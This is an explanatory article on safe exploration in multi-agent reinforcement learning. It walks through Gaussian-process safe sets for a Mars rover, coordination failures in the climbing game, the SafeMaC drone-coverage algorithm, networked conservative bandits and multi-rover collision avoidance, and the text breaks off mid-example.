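# Safe exploration by several learning agents

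## Why exploring safely is harder with several learners

Safe exploration means staying within a safety limit while learning by trial and error. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot, vehicle or program) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that brought the highest rewards. An agent cannot be sure what an untried action will do, and some actions do serious damage the first time. Much of the research deals with a single agent. When several agents learn in the same place, some hazards depend on what they do together, and each agent has to learn about surroundings that include other agents, whose behaviour is changing because they are learning too.

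An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent learns by changing its policy as results come in, and to get informative results it sometimes has to do something other than what currently looks best. The crudest way to do this is to pick an action at random with a small probability, usually written ε, and otherwise pick the action that currently looks best. In *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of exploration methods, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) treat this as the most basic technique and call it inefficient in large problems. It is also a safety problem, because the random choice takes no account of danger.

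The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. At each step, every agent picks an action in a shared state, and the combined actions determine the rewards and the next state. The agents' policies together form a *joint policy*. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the setting for most work on safe exploration.

### One agent and an unknown hazard

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes a rover on Mars. The rover has a model of how it moves, so it can predict that driving north will take it one cell north, but it has no map of the cells that are too steep. It starts with a few cells known to be safe, because otherwise its first move might be unsafe. As it drives, it takes noisy measurements and uses them to estimate the steepness of each cell, with an error bar. It enters a new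 cell only if the pessimistic end of the error bar is within the limit.

The error bars usually come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at each unvisited point and measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance from them. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem on a rover. Murali and colleagues therefore use a simpler estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements, but the logic of the method stays the same.

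The Mars test shows how cautious that logic is. The limit is a slope of 29 degrees, a rise of 0.554 metres per metre. Suppose the rover has taken 25 measurements in or beside a cell and estimates its slope at 20 degrees, a rise of 0.364. With the paper's settings, the error bar is 0.121 on either side. The method also assumes that steepness changes by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next, so the neighbouring cell's rise could be as high as 0.364 + 0.121 + 0.08 = 0.565, and the rover stays out. After 100 measurements, the error bar has shrunk to 0.101 and the worst case is 0.545, so the rover may go in if it also has a safe way back. It can decide this before measuring anything in the new cell because of the assumed limit on how much steepness changes between cells.

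The method guarantees that the rover stays within the limit at every step with probability at least 1−δ, where the user picks δ (5% in the tests). On real Martian terrain data, where a sixth of the cells were too steep, the method produced no violations and a Gaussian-process method produced one. A difference of one violation is weak evidence that the new method is safer. It is more clearly faster, with an exploration phase that took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for the Gaussian-process method.

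Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent needs the smoothness assumption. A safe explorer collects data only inside the zone it already trusts. To enlarge that zone, it must become less uncertain about what lies outside, and data from inside can reduce that uncertainty only if the environment has some kind of continuity. If the environment does, a larger zone yields more data, more data improves the model, and a better model permits a larger zone, until neither the zone nor the model can improve.

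The safe set they find may be much smaller than the true one, though. On a simulated pendulum, Yang and colleagues' method found about 52% of the state-action pairs that are in fact safe. Results can also depend heavily on the assumed bound on how fast the system's response can change. In a simpler task, where the true bound is 1.73, the algorithm found the entire safe zone when given 1.73 or 1.90, but only about 1% of it when given 2.00. The safety guarantee holds only if the bound is not underestimated, but too high an estimate can make the method useless.

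### Unsure of the world, of the others, of oneself

The Mars rover is uncertain only about its environment. In other single-agent work, the agent is instead uncertain about its own dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that must reach a goal between obstacles without knowing exactly how it will respond to its controls. The algorithm samples several plausible versions of the car's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened safety limit in every version. As data come in, the versions grow more alike, and bolder policies can meet the limit.

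In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) handle the same uncertainty with a fallback. Their agent starts with a cautious but suboptimal policy, obtained, for example, from a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and an accumulated cost of 6, it takes the action if the estimate is 3 but hands over at once if the estimate is 5.

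An agent may also be unsure of its own future policy. This hardly matters for a lone learner, but in a group other agents plan around what it will do. A delivery robot that tells its neighbours it will keep left at a junction is only predicting its own behaviour, because the next hour's data may change its policy.

The remaining uncertainty is about the other agents. Unlike a slope, which stays the same while the rover measures it, another learner keeps changing, so a prediction of its behaviour can fail simply because it has learned more since. This is called *non-stationarity*, meaning that what an agent faces changes because other agents change their policies.

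Error bars can mislead when other agents are learning, because the formula assumes that all the data were collected under the same conditions. Suppose a robot has used a corridor 400 times and met another vehicle on 20 of those trips, so it estimates the risk at 5%, give or take about 2 points. The other vehicle then learns a new route and is in the corridor half the time. After 20 more trips and 10 more encounters, the robot's average is 30 in 420, or about 7%, with a narrow error bar, although the true risk is now 50%. Giving recent trips more weight would help, but the error bars would then stay wide, so the robot could classify fewer actions as safe.

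Fallback policies also become less reliable when several agents are learning. Standing still, which is cautious on an empty track, is a poor policy in a lane where the other vehicles have learned to expect movement.

### A bridge that bears one robot

Even if every other agent kept its policy fixed, agents that are each safe on their own could be unsafe together. *Individual safety* means that an agent's own state or action breaks no limit, whatever the others do. *Joint safety* means that the combination of all the agents' states or actions breaks no limit. For example, if two 60-kilogram robots are on a bridge that bears 100 kilograms, each is within the limit, but their combined weight of 120 kilograms makes the bridge fail.

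Suppose each robot explores as the Mars rover does. The first edges onto the bridge, measures how far the deck sags, and concludes that the bridge will hold it. On another day, the second robot does the same and reaches the same conclusion. Neither has made a statistical mistake, but each measured the bridge with only one robot on it. Those measurements help predict whether the bridge will hold both robots only if someone has set up the learning problem in terms of total load.

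A team can be treated as one large agent that chooses everyone's actions at once. This may well be the right approach for two robots, but the number of values to learn grows quickly as agents are added. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the example of seven agents with six actions each. If the agents learn separately, they store a total of 42 values for each state of the world. An agent that learns about combinations of actions needs 279,936 (6^7) values per state. It must also observe what all the others did, which is often difficult with real robots. Hao and colleagues describe the same trade-off between separate learners, which run into non-stationarity, and joint learners, which scale poorly. A popular compromise is to train the agents with access to everyone's information and then let each act on its own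 observations. This suits a team that learns in a simulator, but it is less useful for one that must keep learning after release.

### When everyone experiments at once

When agents explore at random, adding more of them makes it more likely that at least one is exploring in any given step. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, that probability is 1−(1−ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1, it is 0.19 for two agents and 0.88 for twenty, so in a team of twenty, all the agents behave as expected in only about 12% of steps.

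Joint hazards depend on coincidences, and these grow faster still. The chance that two agents both explore in the same step is 0.01. The chance that two or more out of twenty do so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 = 0.61.

Suppose a robot waiting at the bridge explores by driving onto it. Two robots would then overload the bridge in one step out of a hundred on average, which gives a 63% chance of at least one collapse over a hundred steps. With twenty robots, the chance of a collapse is 61% in the first step.

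The designer can make each agent explore less. To keep the chance that at least one of twenty agents explores in a given step at 0.1, each agent may explore in only about one step in 190. Each agent then tries alternatives about 19 times less often than before, and any given pair explores at the same time about 360 times less often. If a good outcome requires two agents to change their actions at once, the team may never find it.

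One agent's exploration also disrupts what the others learn. Matignon and colleagues, who introduced this idea, call it the alter-exploration problem. If one agent tries a random action and the whole team receives a penalty, a second agent cannot tell whether a teammate has changed its policy for good, a teammate has experimented once, or the environment is noisy. If the second agent responds by lowering its estimate of its own good action, its later behavior changes, and the first agent has to adapt. Agents that adapt quickly can keep disrupting one another's learning in this way for a long time.

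### The climbing game

A small game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows the damage. Two agents simultaneously choose action a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet. Neither knows the payoffs beforehand. The last column gives each action's average payoff while the partner is still choosing at random.

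| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best outcome by far is for both to play a. But an agent that judges its actions by what they have earned so far ranks a as the worst of the three, because a third of the time it gets −30. Action c never has a negative payoff, so the agent gradually shifts to c. The partner's averages (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67) push it the same way, and both end up playing c for a payoff of 5. For the agent, a would look better than c only if the partner played a more than 61% of the time and split the rest evenly between b and c, which the partner has no reason to do until the agent plays a.

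If the agents keep exploring, they do not stay at 5. With the partner at c, the agent finds that b gives 6. Once it has switched to b, the partner finds that b gives 7. The simulated learners of Claus and Boutilier settled there. Both playing b is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Both playing a, which gives 11, is also an equilibrium, but the agents cannot reach it from 7 in a single step, because if one tries a while the other still plays b, both get −30. Claus and Boutilier proved that such learners almost surely end in an equilibrium if their exploration dies away suitably, but the theorem does not guarantee that they reach the one that gives 11.

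When Matignon and colleagues ran the game 500 times with ordinary independent learners and their best-tuned exploration schedule, only 16% of the trials ended at 11. Optimistic learners, which remember only the best result each action has ever given, reached 11 every time because they treat every penalty as the result of another agent's exploration. In a version of the game where both playing b pays 14 or 0 at random, still 7 on average, their success rate fell to 7%, because an agent that remembers only the 14 treats b as the best action.

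Optimism of this kind can also make exploration less safe. Matignon and colleagues tested the same algorithms on two predators that hunt a prey on a grid, with a penalty whenever the predators collide or one attacks without the other's support. Over the last 1,000 test trials, the optimistic learners collected 6,109 penalties and the ordinary ones 2,325. The ordinary learners also caught the fewest prey of any method in the comparison, which partly explains their lower penalty count.

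If the −30 represents a crash, and no crash is allowed during learning, the agents can get from 7 to 11 only by agreeing to switch to a in the same step. From 5, they can reach 11 without a crash by moving one at a time. One agent switches to a and accepts a payoff of 0 while the other stays at c, and then the other switches to a as well. But if the second agent experiments with b while the first is playing a, both get −30. The route is therefore safe only if the first agent knows when its partner will experiment, which it can't learn from any amount of data about the payoffs.

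### What a claim of safety covers

In this field, "safe" can refer to guarantees of quite different strength. The guarantee for the Mars rover holds at every step with high probability. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. give a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the *expected* cost stays within a budget in every episode of learning. This limits the average cost of a run, which suits fuel or wear and tear. It is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a policy that does damage of 100 in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, meets an expected budget of 1.

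Some safety claims also rest on measurements instead of proof. Vignola and colleagues prove their guarantee for Gaussian-process models and a number of sampled dynamics that they say can be large. In practice, they find that far fewer samples suffice, and for bigger problems they replace the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks. These choices are reasonable, but the evidence for safety then comes from their experimental runs and applies only to similar conditions. Wendl and colleagues describe the field as split between methods with guarantees that struggle to scale and methods that scale but often fail to ensure safety during learning.

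"High probability" also means different things in different theorems. For the rover, δ is the allowed probability of failure over the entire run. The proof divides it among all the cells and both quantities being measured, so on a map of 1,600 cells with δ at 5%, each error bar may fail with a probability of only 1 in 64,000. In other theorems, the allowance grows during learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a proof that every policy tried stays within its constraints with probability at least 1−Tδ, where T is the number of iterations. With δ at 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 iterations has a 10% allowance for failure. At 10,000 iterations the guaranteed probability falls to zero, so the user has to start with a smaller δ.

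A safety guarantee similarly weakens as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of twenty agents has a 95% guarantee. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the only safe method is to add up the twenty 5% failure allowances, which total 100% and leave the team with no guarantee. To guarantee 95% for the team this way, each agent needs 99.75%. Even then, the sum covers only the limits that an agent can break by itself. Two robots can break a shared limit by standing on the bridge at the same time, even if all twenty guarantees hold.

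## Drones that share one map of unknown hazards

A thunderstorm is a simpler hazard than an overloaded bridge, because it endangers a drone whether or not other drones are nearby. If every hazard depends only on an agent's own location, agents can explore together without predicting one another's actions, and each agent's readings are useful to all of them. Four rovers with a shared map could collect the 100 measurements from the Mars example in the time one rover takes to collect 25.

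*Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) proposes SafeMaC, an algorithm that works with a shared map of this kind. The paper's main example is a team of three drones that monitors gorilla nests in the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary in Cameroon. The goal is for the drones to hover where they can see as many nests as possible. The locations of the nests and of weather bad enough to bring a drone down are unknown at the start.

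### Spreading the drones out

The sanctuary is a grid V of cells, and ρ(v) is the density of nests in cell v. A drone at position xⁱ sees a patch of cells around it, Dⁱ. The coverage of a set of positions X is

F(X; ρ, V) = (1/|V|) × Σᵢ Σ ρ(v),

where |V| is the number of cells and the inner sum runs over the cells that drone i sees and drones 1 to i−1 do not. Nests that two drones can both see therefore count once.

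Even with a complete map of the nests, finding the best positions is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast exact method for large teams. SafeMaC uses a greedy method that places the drones one at a time, each where it adds the most coverage. Suppose four clusters of nests lie in a row, with 3, 4, 4 and 3 nests, and each of two drones can watch two neighbouring clusters. The greedy method puts the first drone over the middle two clusters, where it sees 8 nests. The second drone can then add only 3, for a total of 11. Placing one drone over each half of the row would cover all 14.

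The greedy method can't do much worse than this, because coverage has diminishing returns. A drone over the first two clusters adds 7 nests if it is alone, but 3 if another drone already watches the middle. Coverage is *submodular*, which means that a position never adds more to a group of drones than it would to a smaller group within it.

Suppose the best arrangement of N drones covers an amount OPT, and the greedy method has covered C so far. Adding all N of the best positions to the current ones would bring the total to at least OPT, so together they would add at least OPT − C. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would add at least (OPT − C)/N by itself. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each placement closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap to OPT. After N placements, the gap is at most (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of OPT. This fraction is below 1/e, or about 37%, for every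 N, so the greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. For three drones, the guarantee is about 70%. Guaranteeing a fraction better than 1 − 1/e in general is NP-hard, though greedy placements usually cover more than the guaranteed fraction in practice.

### Cells that are safe, and cells that might be

Let q(v) be the safety margin of cell v, so that v is safe if q(v) ≥ 0. The drones share two Gaussian processes, one for the nests and one for the margin. For each cell, the second model gives a mean μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v), from which SafeMaC computes a lower and an upper bound:

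l(v) = μ(v) − βσ(v) and u(v) = μ(v) + βσ(v).

A larger multiplier β makes the bounds more cautious. If a new bound is looser than the one from an earlier round, the algorithm keeps the earlier one, so the interval for a cell never widens.

As with the Mars rover, the method needs an assumed limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. Given a set S of cells that it already accepts as safe, and writing d(v, z) for the distance between two cells, SafeMaC forms two larger sets:

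- The *pessimistic safe set* contains every cell v for which some z in S satisfies l(z) − L·d(v, z) ≥ 0.
- The *optimistic safe set* contains every cell v for which some z in S satisfies u(z) − ε − L·d(v, z) ≥ 0.

Suppose the estimated margin at z is 0.30, give or take 0.12, and the margin can change by at most 0.05 per cell. The lower bound is 0.18, so every cell up to three steps away is safe even in the worst plausible case. The upper bound is 0.42. With ε at 0.02, further readings at z could at best prove that cells up to eight steps away are safe. The readings at z therefore leave cells four to eight steps away undecided. If more readings shrink the error to 0.05, the pessimistic limit grows to five steps and the optimistic one falls to six. SafeMaC applies both rules repeatedly, using newly added cells as z, so the optimistic set can extend far into unvisited areas. ε stops the drones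 from taking endless readings at cells that are only just safe.

A cell must also be accessible, a condition that comes from GoOSE, an earlier single-agent algorithm. SafeMaC adds a cell to the pessimistic set only if the agent can reach it from S and return to S along cells that meet the pessimistic rule. The return requirement matters for a vehicle that can slide down a slope it cannot climb. Prajapat and colleagues assume for simplicity that every move is reversible, so the agent can return safely along the path it took to the cell.

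The drones fly only in the pessimistic set. They choose their targets from the optimistic set, and those targets determine which cells are worth proving safe.

### Where to measure

Coverage is a sum over a whole patch, but a drone measures the density at one cell at a time. If it always measures at the centre of its patch, it learns the density there very well but may remain badly wrong about the rest. Prajapat and colleagues therefore choose where a drone measures separately from where it would hover. In MacOpt, their algorithm for places without hazards, the greedy method chooses patches using the upper bound on the density, so a patch can be chosen either because it has many nests or because no drone has measured there yet. Each drone then measures at the cell in its patch where the density is most uncertain, leaving out cells that belong to drones placed before it, which also keeps the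 drones from duplicating one another's work.

They prove that MacOpt's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Regret* here is the total amount by which coverage falls short of 63% of the best possible, because even a team with a perfect map could not efficiently guarantee more. On the gorilla map in good weather, MacOpt reached up to 25% more coverage than a version that measured at the centres of the patches, which got stuck in a poor arrangement.

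SafeMaC adds the hazards. One pass through its loop goes as follows:

1. The greedy method places the drones as in MacOpt, but only on cells in the optimistic or pessimistic set. If unsafe ground separates some drones from the rest, it places each group within its own region.
2. Each drone gets a goal in its patch, the cell with the most uncertain density. Once the density in the patches is well known, the goal becomes the undecided cell with the most uncertain safety margin.
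3. If every goal is in the pessimistic set, the drones fly there, measure the density and update the shared model.
4. If some goals are still undecided, the drones with those goals measure the safety margin instead, from cells that are already safe. The algorithm looks for safe cells where a good reading could extend the pessimistic set towards the goal, and picks the most uncertain of them.
5. The algorithm recomputes both safe sets. If the region open to a group has changed, it places that group again.

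The loop stops when the drones know the density in the chosen patches accurately enough and no cell in those patches is undecided. The fourth step is the important one because the drones investigate a possible storm only if it lies between them and a promising patch, so they may never learn about weather in a corner with few nests. In the worst case, every part of the map matters, and SafeMaC needs about as many readings as an algorithm that explores everything first.

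If the operator needs positions before the loop finishes, SafeMaC can recommend the best arrangement it has found within the pessimistic set, judged by the lower bound on the density. That arrangement may be poor, but its value is at least what the algorithm calculated, as long as the bounds hold.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem assumes that the drones are identical, that each starts in a safe cell, and that every move takes a drone exactly where the map of possible moves predicts. All drones finish their measurements before any starts the next round. The safety margin must change by at most L per unit of distance. The Gaussian process's *kernel*, a formula for how closely the values at two cells should resemble each other, also defines a norm that is large for functions that vary more than the kernel predicts. The margin's norm must be at most a known number B, and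 a similar condition applies to the density of nests.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, q(x) ≥ 0 at every cell x that any drone visits. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches, after a finite number of rounds, positions Xₜ with

F(Xₜ; ρ, R₀) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F(X*; ρ, R_ε) − ε_ρ.

Here R₀ is the region the drones can reach safely, R_ε is the part they can reach while keeping a margin of ε, and X* is the best arrangement within R_ε. The drones get at least 63% of the best coverage available to a slightly more cautious team that knew everything in advance, minus a small error ε_ρ that the user chooses. If the drones are in separate regions, both sides become sums over the groups.

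However many drones share the map, all of them are safe as long as its bounds hold. One failure allowance δ therefore covers the whole team, whereas the allowances for drones with separate maps would add up. The drawback is that the drones would fail together, since they would all treat a storm cell as safe if the map wrongly showed it as safe.

The safety part of the proof handles the drones one at a time. Each drone runs its own copy of GoOSE on the pooled readings, so the single-agent result applies to each copy. This argument is sound, but only because nothing in q depends on the other drones.

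The theorem does not prove that pooling saves time, although it clearly should. The upper limit on the number of rounds rises with the number of drones, because the proof counts only one useful reading of the hazard per round but allows for the additional information that N drones could collect. This is a weakness in the bound, and adding drones probably does not slow exploration.

The assumed safe starting points can be hard to find, and pooled experience may help with this too. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) deals with tuning antennas, where a bad setting leaves too many users with a poor signal. Its algorithm builds the initial safe set from experience with other antenna-tuning problems, so the safety of the first trials depends on how similar the new problem is to the old ones.

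### The tests

Prajapat and colleagues tested SafeMaC in simulation with three drones, each of which could see every cell within five steps. They used three settings:

- In the synthetic setting, they drew both the density and the hazard at random from a Gaussian process on a grid of 30 by 30 cells.
- In the obstacle setting, block-shaped obstacles stood on a grid of the same size, and the safety margin depended on the distance to the nearest one, which a range sensor could supply.
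- In the gorilla setting, they fitted the density to real nest counts from Kagwene and used cloud cover as a stand-in for dangerous weather, on a slightly larger grid of 34 by 34 cells.

They averaged the results over 50 instances of each setting, but the ten environments in the gorilla setting differed only in where the drones started.

One rival algorithm explored the whole reachable region before looking for good positions. SafeMaC reached similar coverage with up to 50% fewer samples. The other rival, PassiveMaC, ran MacOpt inside the pessimistic set and learned about the hazard only where it was measuring nests. It finished quickly but with much lower coverage, because it never deliberately checked whether the ground beyond its safe set was also safe. The same pattern appeared in gorilla-nest tests with up to 15 drones and grids of up to 60 by 60 cells.

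These tests do not use the theorem's error bars. The theorem requires a multiplier of

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is now the noise in the readings and γ is the most information that the team's readings could provide. In the experiments the multiplier is simply 3. For the synthetic maps, one can work out roughly how large the difference is. A function drawn at random from a Gaussian process on 900 cells has a norm of about √900, so B alone would have to be about 30. Error bars ten times as wide need about a hundred times as many readings to shrink to the same size, and the drones would hardly get anywhere.

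Prajapat and colleagues say that a multiplier of 3 keeps the drones safe in practice. This is plausible because, if the model is right, the true margin at any given cell falls below the lower bound in only about one case in 740. But that does not guarantee safety for the whole flight, which involves hundreds of cells and many rounds. The efficiency results and the safety theorem therefore apply to two differently tuned versions of the algorithm.

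### Collisions, moving storms and gusts of wind

The safety margin depends only on location, so the theorem does not rule out collisions between drones over a safe cell. The greedy method tends to spread out the hovering positions, but it does not keep the drones apart on their way there. Prajapat and colleagues leave detailed flight-path planning to other software, which would also have to prevent collisions.

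In *Cooperative Gaussian process-based model predictive control for safe multi-agent navigation* (Riemens, van der Veen and Rajan, 2026), each agent has an imperfect model of its own motion and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error. Agents leave more room when predictions are more uncertain, which keeps the chance of coming too close below a set level. Neighbouring agents exchange their planned trajectories and need no central controller. A real team of drones would also need to pool measurements of the ground, as agents do in SafeMaC.

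SafeMaC also assumes that hazards do not change over time. Each cell has a fixed q(v), and the algorithm never loosens a bound on it. A cell the drones have shown to be safe in the morning therefore stays safe on the map in the afternoon, even if new readings there suggest a storm. This is harmless for rocks and steep slopes. But weather moves, so in the gorilla sanctuary the guarantee covers only flights short enough for the clouds to stay roughly where they are.

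*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which deals with a single agent, drops the assumption that a move always ends where the agent intended, as it may not in gusty wind. Like SafeMaC, it keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set. It first finds the states that look safe in themselves, then removes those from which the agent, whose movements are partly random, could not return safely to the current safe set.

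*SEAMLiS* (2026) is about teams of robots that have no central controller and do not wait for one another. Each robot keeps its own map and occasionally receives a few items from its neighbours, such as their positions, velocities and possible next goals, at irregular times. Robots in this setting often plan as though unknown ground were passable. The plan is then corrected by *safety filters*, which are controllers that change an intended action as little as possible to keep it safe. One filter keeps the robot away from obstacles and robots it knows about. Another controls which way the robot faces, so that it sees the edge of the unknown area early enough to avoid whatever is there. Unlike SafeMaC, this approach does not assume that hazards vary smoothly, so it is better suited to walls and pillars. However, its sensors must be able to detect hazards from a distance, which may not be possible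 for a patch of soft ground.

The drones may also be able to share less. In *Gaussian Processes UCB for decentralized coverage control under unknown density* (Guidone, Monegaglia and colleagues, 2025), each agent keeps its own model based on a small selection of readings and shares that selection only with its neighbours. With 1,000 readings and a selection of 50, this takes about 1/400 as much computation as an ordinary Gaussian process. In 45 simulated runs with five to seven agents, selections of 50, 100 and 200 readings gave almost the same coverage, and all three did better than a method with one central model.

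Guidone and colleagues' work includes no hazards, but their idea looks compatible with safe exploration. Leaving out readings makes a Gaussian process less certain, so a drone whose hazard map uses fewer readings would usually have wider error bars and a smaller safe set. It could move less freely but need not take more risk, provided that the kernel stays fixed. Guidone and colleagues' agents, however, adjust the kernel as they go.

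None of this helps if the hazard depends on what the other agents choose. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) calls this case an open challenge for teams without a central node.

### Pooling rewards over a network

In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025) quantify what each extra agent contributes. A *bandit* is a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and gets a noisy reward, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next. The agents might be recommendation systems that serve different groups of users, and an action is "unsafe" if it performs much worse than the existing system.

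Each of N agents has an unknown list of numbers, θⁱ, and an action x earns it an expected reward of x·θⁱ. What counts is the average over the network, x·θ, where θ is the mean of all the θⁱ. In every round, one randomly chosen agent picks the action, all agents play it, and each observes its own noisy reward. The action must satisfy

x·θ ≥ (1 − α) × (the baseline's expected reward),

where the baseline is an existing policy whose expected reward everyone knows. If the baseline earns 0.5 and α is 0.2, no round may have an expected reward below 0.4. This limit applies in every round, so good rounds cannot make up for a bad one.

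At first the agents know too little to prove that any new action meets the floor, so they play the baseline action with a random change small enough that even the worst outcome is acceptable. If a random action could earn as little as −1, a mixture of 14/15 baseline and 1/15 random action earns at least 14/15 × 0.5 − 1/15 = 0.4, which is exactly the floor. These small changes provide data in every direction. Once the agents have enough data, the one whose turn it is finds the actions that meet the floor for every plausible θ and picks the most promising. SafeMaC combines caution and optimism in the same way, but it starts from a safe cell, while these agents start from the existing system.

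Each agent observes only its own reward and can communicate only with its neighbours in the network, so the algorithm alternates between acting and reaching a consensus. After each new action, every agent repeatedly mixes its estimate of the network's average reward with its neighbours' estimates, until every agent's error is at most 1/s in episode s. The agents keep playing the same action during these exchanges.

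Averaging over N agents with independent noise divides the typical size of the noise by √N, so a hundred agents should learn about θ with a tenth of the error. The regret bound of Afsharrad and colleagues contains the same factor. Up to logarithms and constants, they state it as

(d/√N) × √T × (1 + log(NT)/√log(1/|λ₂|)),

where d is the number of entries in θ, T is the number of rounds, and |λ₂| is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if information spreads slowly through the network. The initial period of cautious play adds only a smaller term, so in this model safety costs little in the long run.

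The measured gain is smaller than √N for large networks. The table compares the average error in the estimate of θ after 1,000 rounds, when every agent is connected to every other, with the error expected if the single-agent error shrank as 1/√N.

| Number of agents | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error (thousandths) | 3.26 | 1.06 | 0.554 | 0.517 |
| Error if it fell as 1/√N | 3.26 | 1.03 | 0.326 | 0.103 |

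The first ten agents bring almost the full benefit, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds hardly any. One possible reason is that the formula for the algorithm's error bars has three parts, and only the part for noise shrinks as agents join. The other two allow for imperfect consensus and for a standard adjustment that keeps early estimates stable. In the experiments, the noise part after 1,000 episodes is about 0.05 for a single agent, while the other two add up to about 3.48. A hundred agents therefore narrow the error bars by only about 1%, so the set of actions that the algorithm can prove safe hardly grows, although the estimate is much better. The stated regret bound omits these two other parts. If rewards were much noisier, the noise part would dominate and extra agents would help far more.

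Communication also takes time. In the hundredth episode of a network with 100 agents, the formula gives 9 rounds of exchange if the network is well connected (|λ₂| = 0.5), so the agents can try a new action every 10 rounds. If it is poorly connected (|λ₂| = 0.99), they need 70 rounds of exchange and can try a new action only every 71. In simulations with 100 agents and 20,000 rounds, Afsharrad and colleagues varied the number of neighbours per agent from 4 to 99, and regret fell as the number of neighbours rose. A stricter floor raised regret because the agents had to play cautiously for longer. The expected reward stayed above the floor in every network they tested.

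The long exchanges also leave a gap in the safety argument. The algorithm checks an action against the baseline's reward at the start of an episode, but that reward can change from round to round. If the baseline improves from 0.5 to 0.6 during an exchange of 70 rounds, the floor rises from 0.4 to 0.48, and an action that only just met the old floor falls below the new one for the remaining rounds. The safety guarantee holds only if the baseline's reward does not rise within an episode, or if the agents allow for a rise when they choose an action.

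The floor protects the agents' average, not each agent. If an action's expected value is 0.56 for nine agents and −1 for the tenth, the average is 0.404, which is above the floor of 0.4. The algorithm may then play the action, and the tenth agent's users would get much worse service than under the baseline.

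## A rover that must predict nineteen others

Rovers that might collide need to know where the others are heading, unlike drones that share a map of storms. In *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020) propose an algorithm for a rover that explores unknown terrain among other rovers, with no central controller and no messages between them. All the rovers move at the same time. Each can see where the others are and what they have just done, but does not know their policies.

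An unknown function r(s) gives both the reward and the safety margin at position s. On Mars, r is the altitude, because a rover that goes too low may be impossible to recover. A position is individually safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. A combination of positions is jointly safe if it doesn't count as a collision, and the rover knows from the start which combinations do. Zhu and colleagues assume that r is the same for every rover, so whatever the rover learns about the terrain also helps it predict where the others will want to go.

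### Two tests for every move

As in SafeMaC, the rover estimates altitude using the lower end of a Gaussian process's error bar. A move can end in any of several places, and the average of these estimates over those places must be at least h. The move must also have a probability of at least τ of ending somewhere from which the rover could return, step by step, to ground already classified as safe.

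Because this test uses an average, a move can pass despite a substantial chance of ending somewhere unsafe. Suppose the threshold h is −0.5 on a normalised scale, and a move has a 90% chance of ending on ground with a pessimistic altitude of 0.2 and a 10% chance of ending in a pit at −3. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.12, so the move passes. The return condition may not rule it out either, because that condition concerns the way out of the pit, not its depth.

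For collisions, the rover calculates a lower bound on the probability that a move avoids every jointly unsafe combination. This bound must be at least c, which was 0.7 in the experiments. Suppose two neighbours could enter the spot the rover is aiming for, with probabilities of at most 20% and 10%. The chance that neither does is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so the move is allowed. A third neighbour with a probability of at most 5% would lower the bound to about 68%, and the move would be rejected.

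Among the moves that pass both tests, the rover picks the best one for its objective, such as earning a high long-run reward or visiting the place with the most uncertain altitude. If no move passes both, it takes the one with the lowest risk of collision. This fallback ignores the terrain, so the rover could drive into a crater to avoid a neighbour.

### Three numbers for each neighbour

The collision test requires a probability for every move a neighbour might make. To get these probabilities, the rover uses its own terrain model to calculate each move's long-run value, which is the altitude at the next position plus a discounted sum of later altitudes. Each value has a mean, a lower bound and an upper bound.

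The rover then assumes that a neighbour chooses in one of two ways. With probability ε the neighbour is optimistic and prefers moves with a high upper bound, which draws it towards unexplored ground. Otherwise it prefers moves with a high mean. Both kinds of choice are noisy, and the probability of a move is proportional to

exp(value / T).

T is called the temperature. When T is near zero, the neighbour always takes the best move, and when T is very high, it moves at random. Optimistic and ordinary choices have separate temperatures, so with ε each neighbour has three unknown numbers, and nineteen neighbours have 57. Here is an example with both temperatures at 1.

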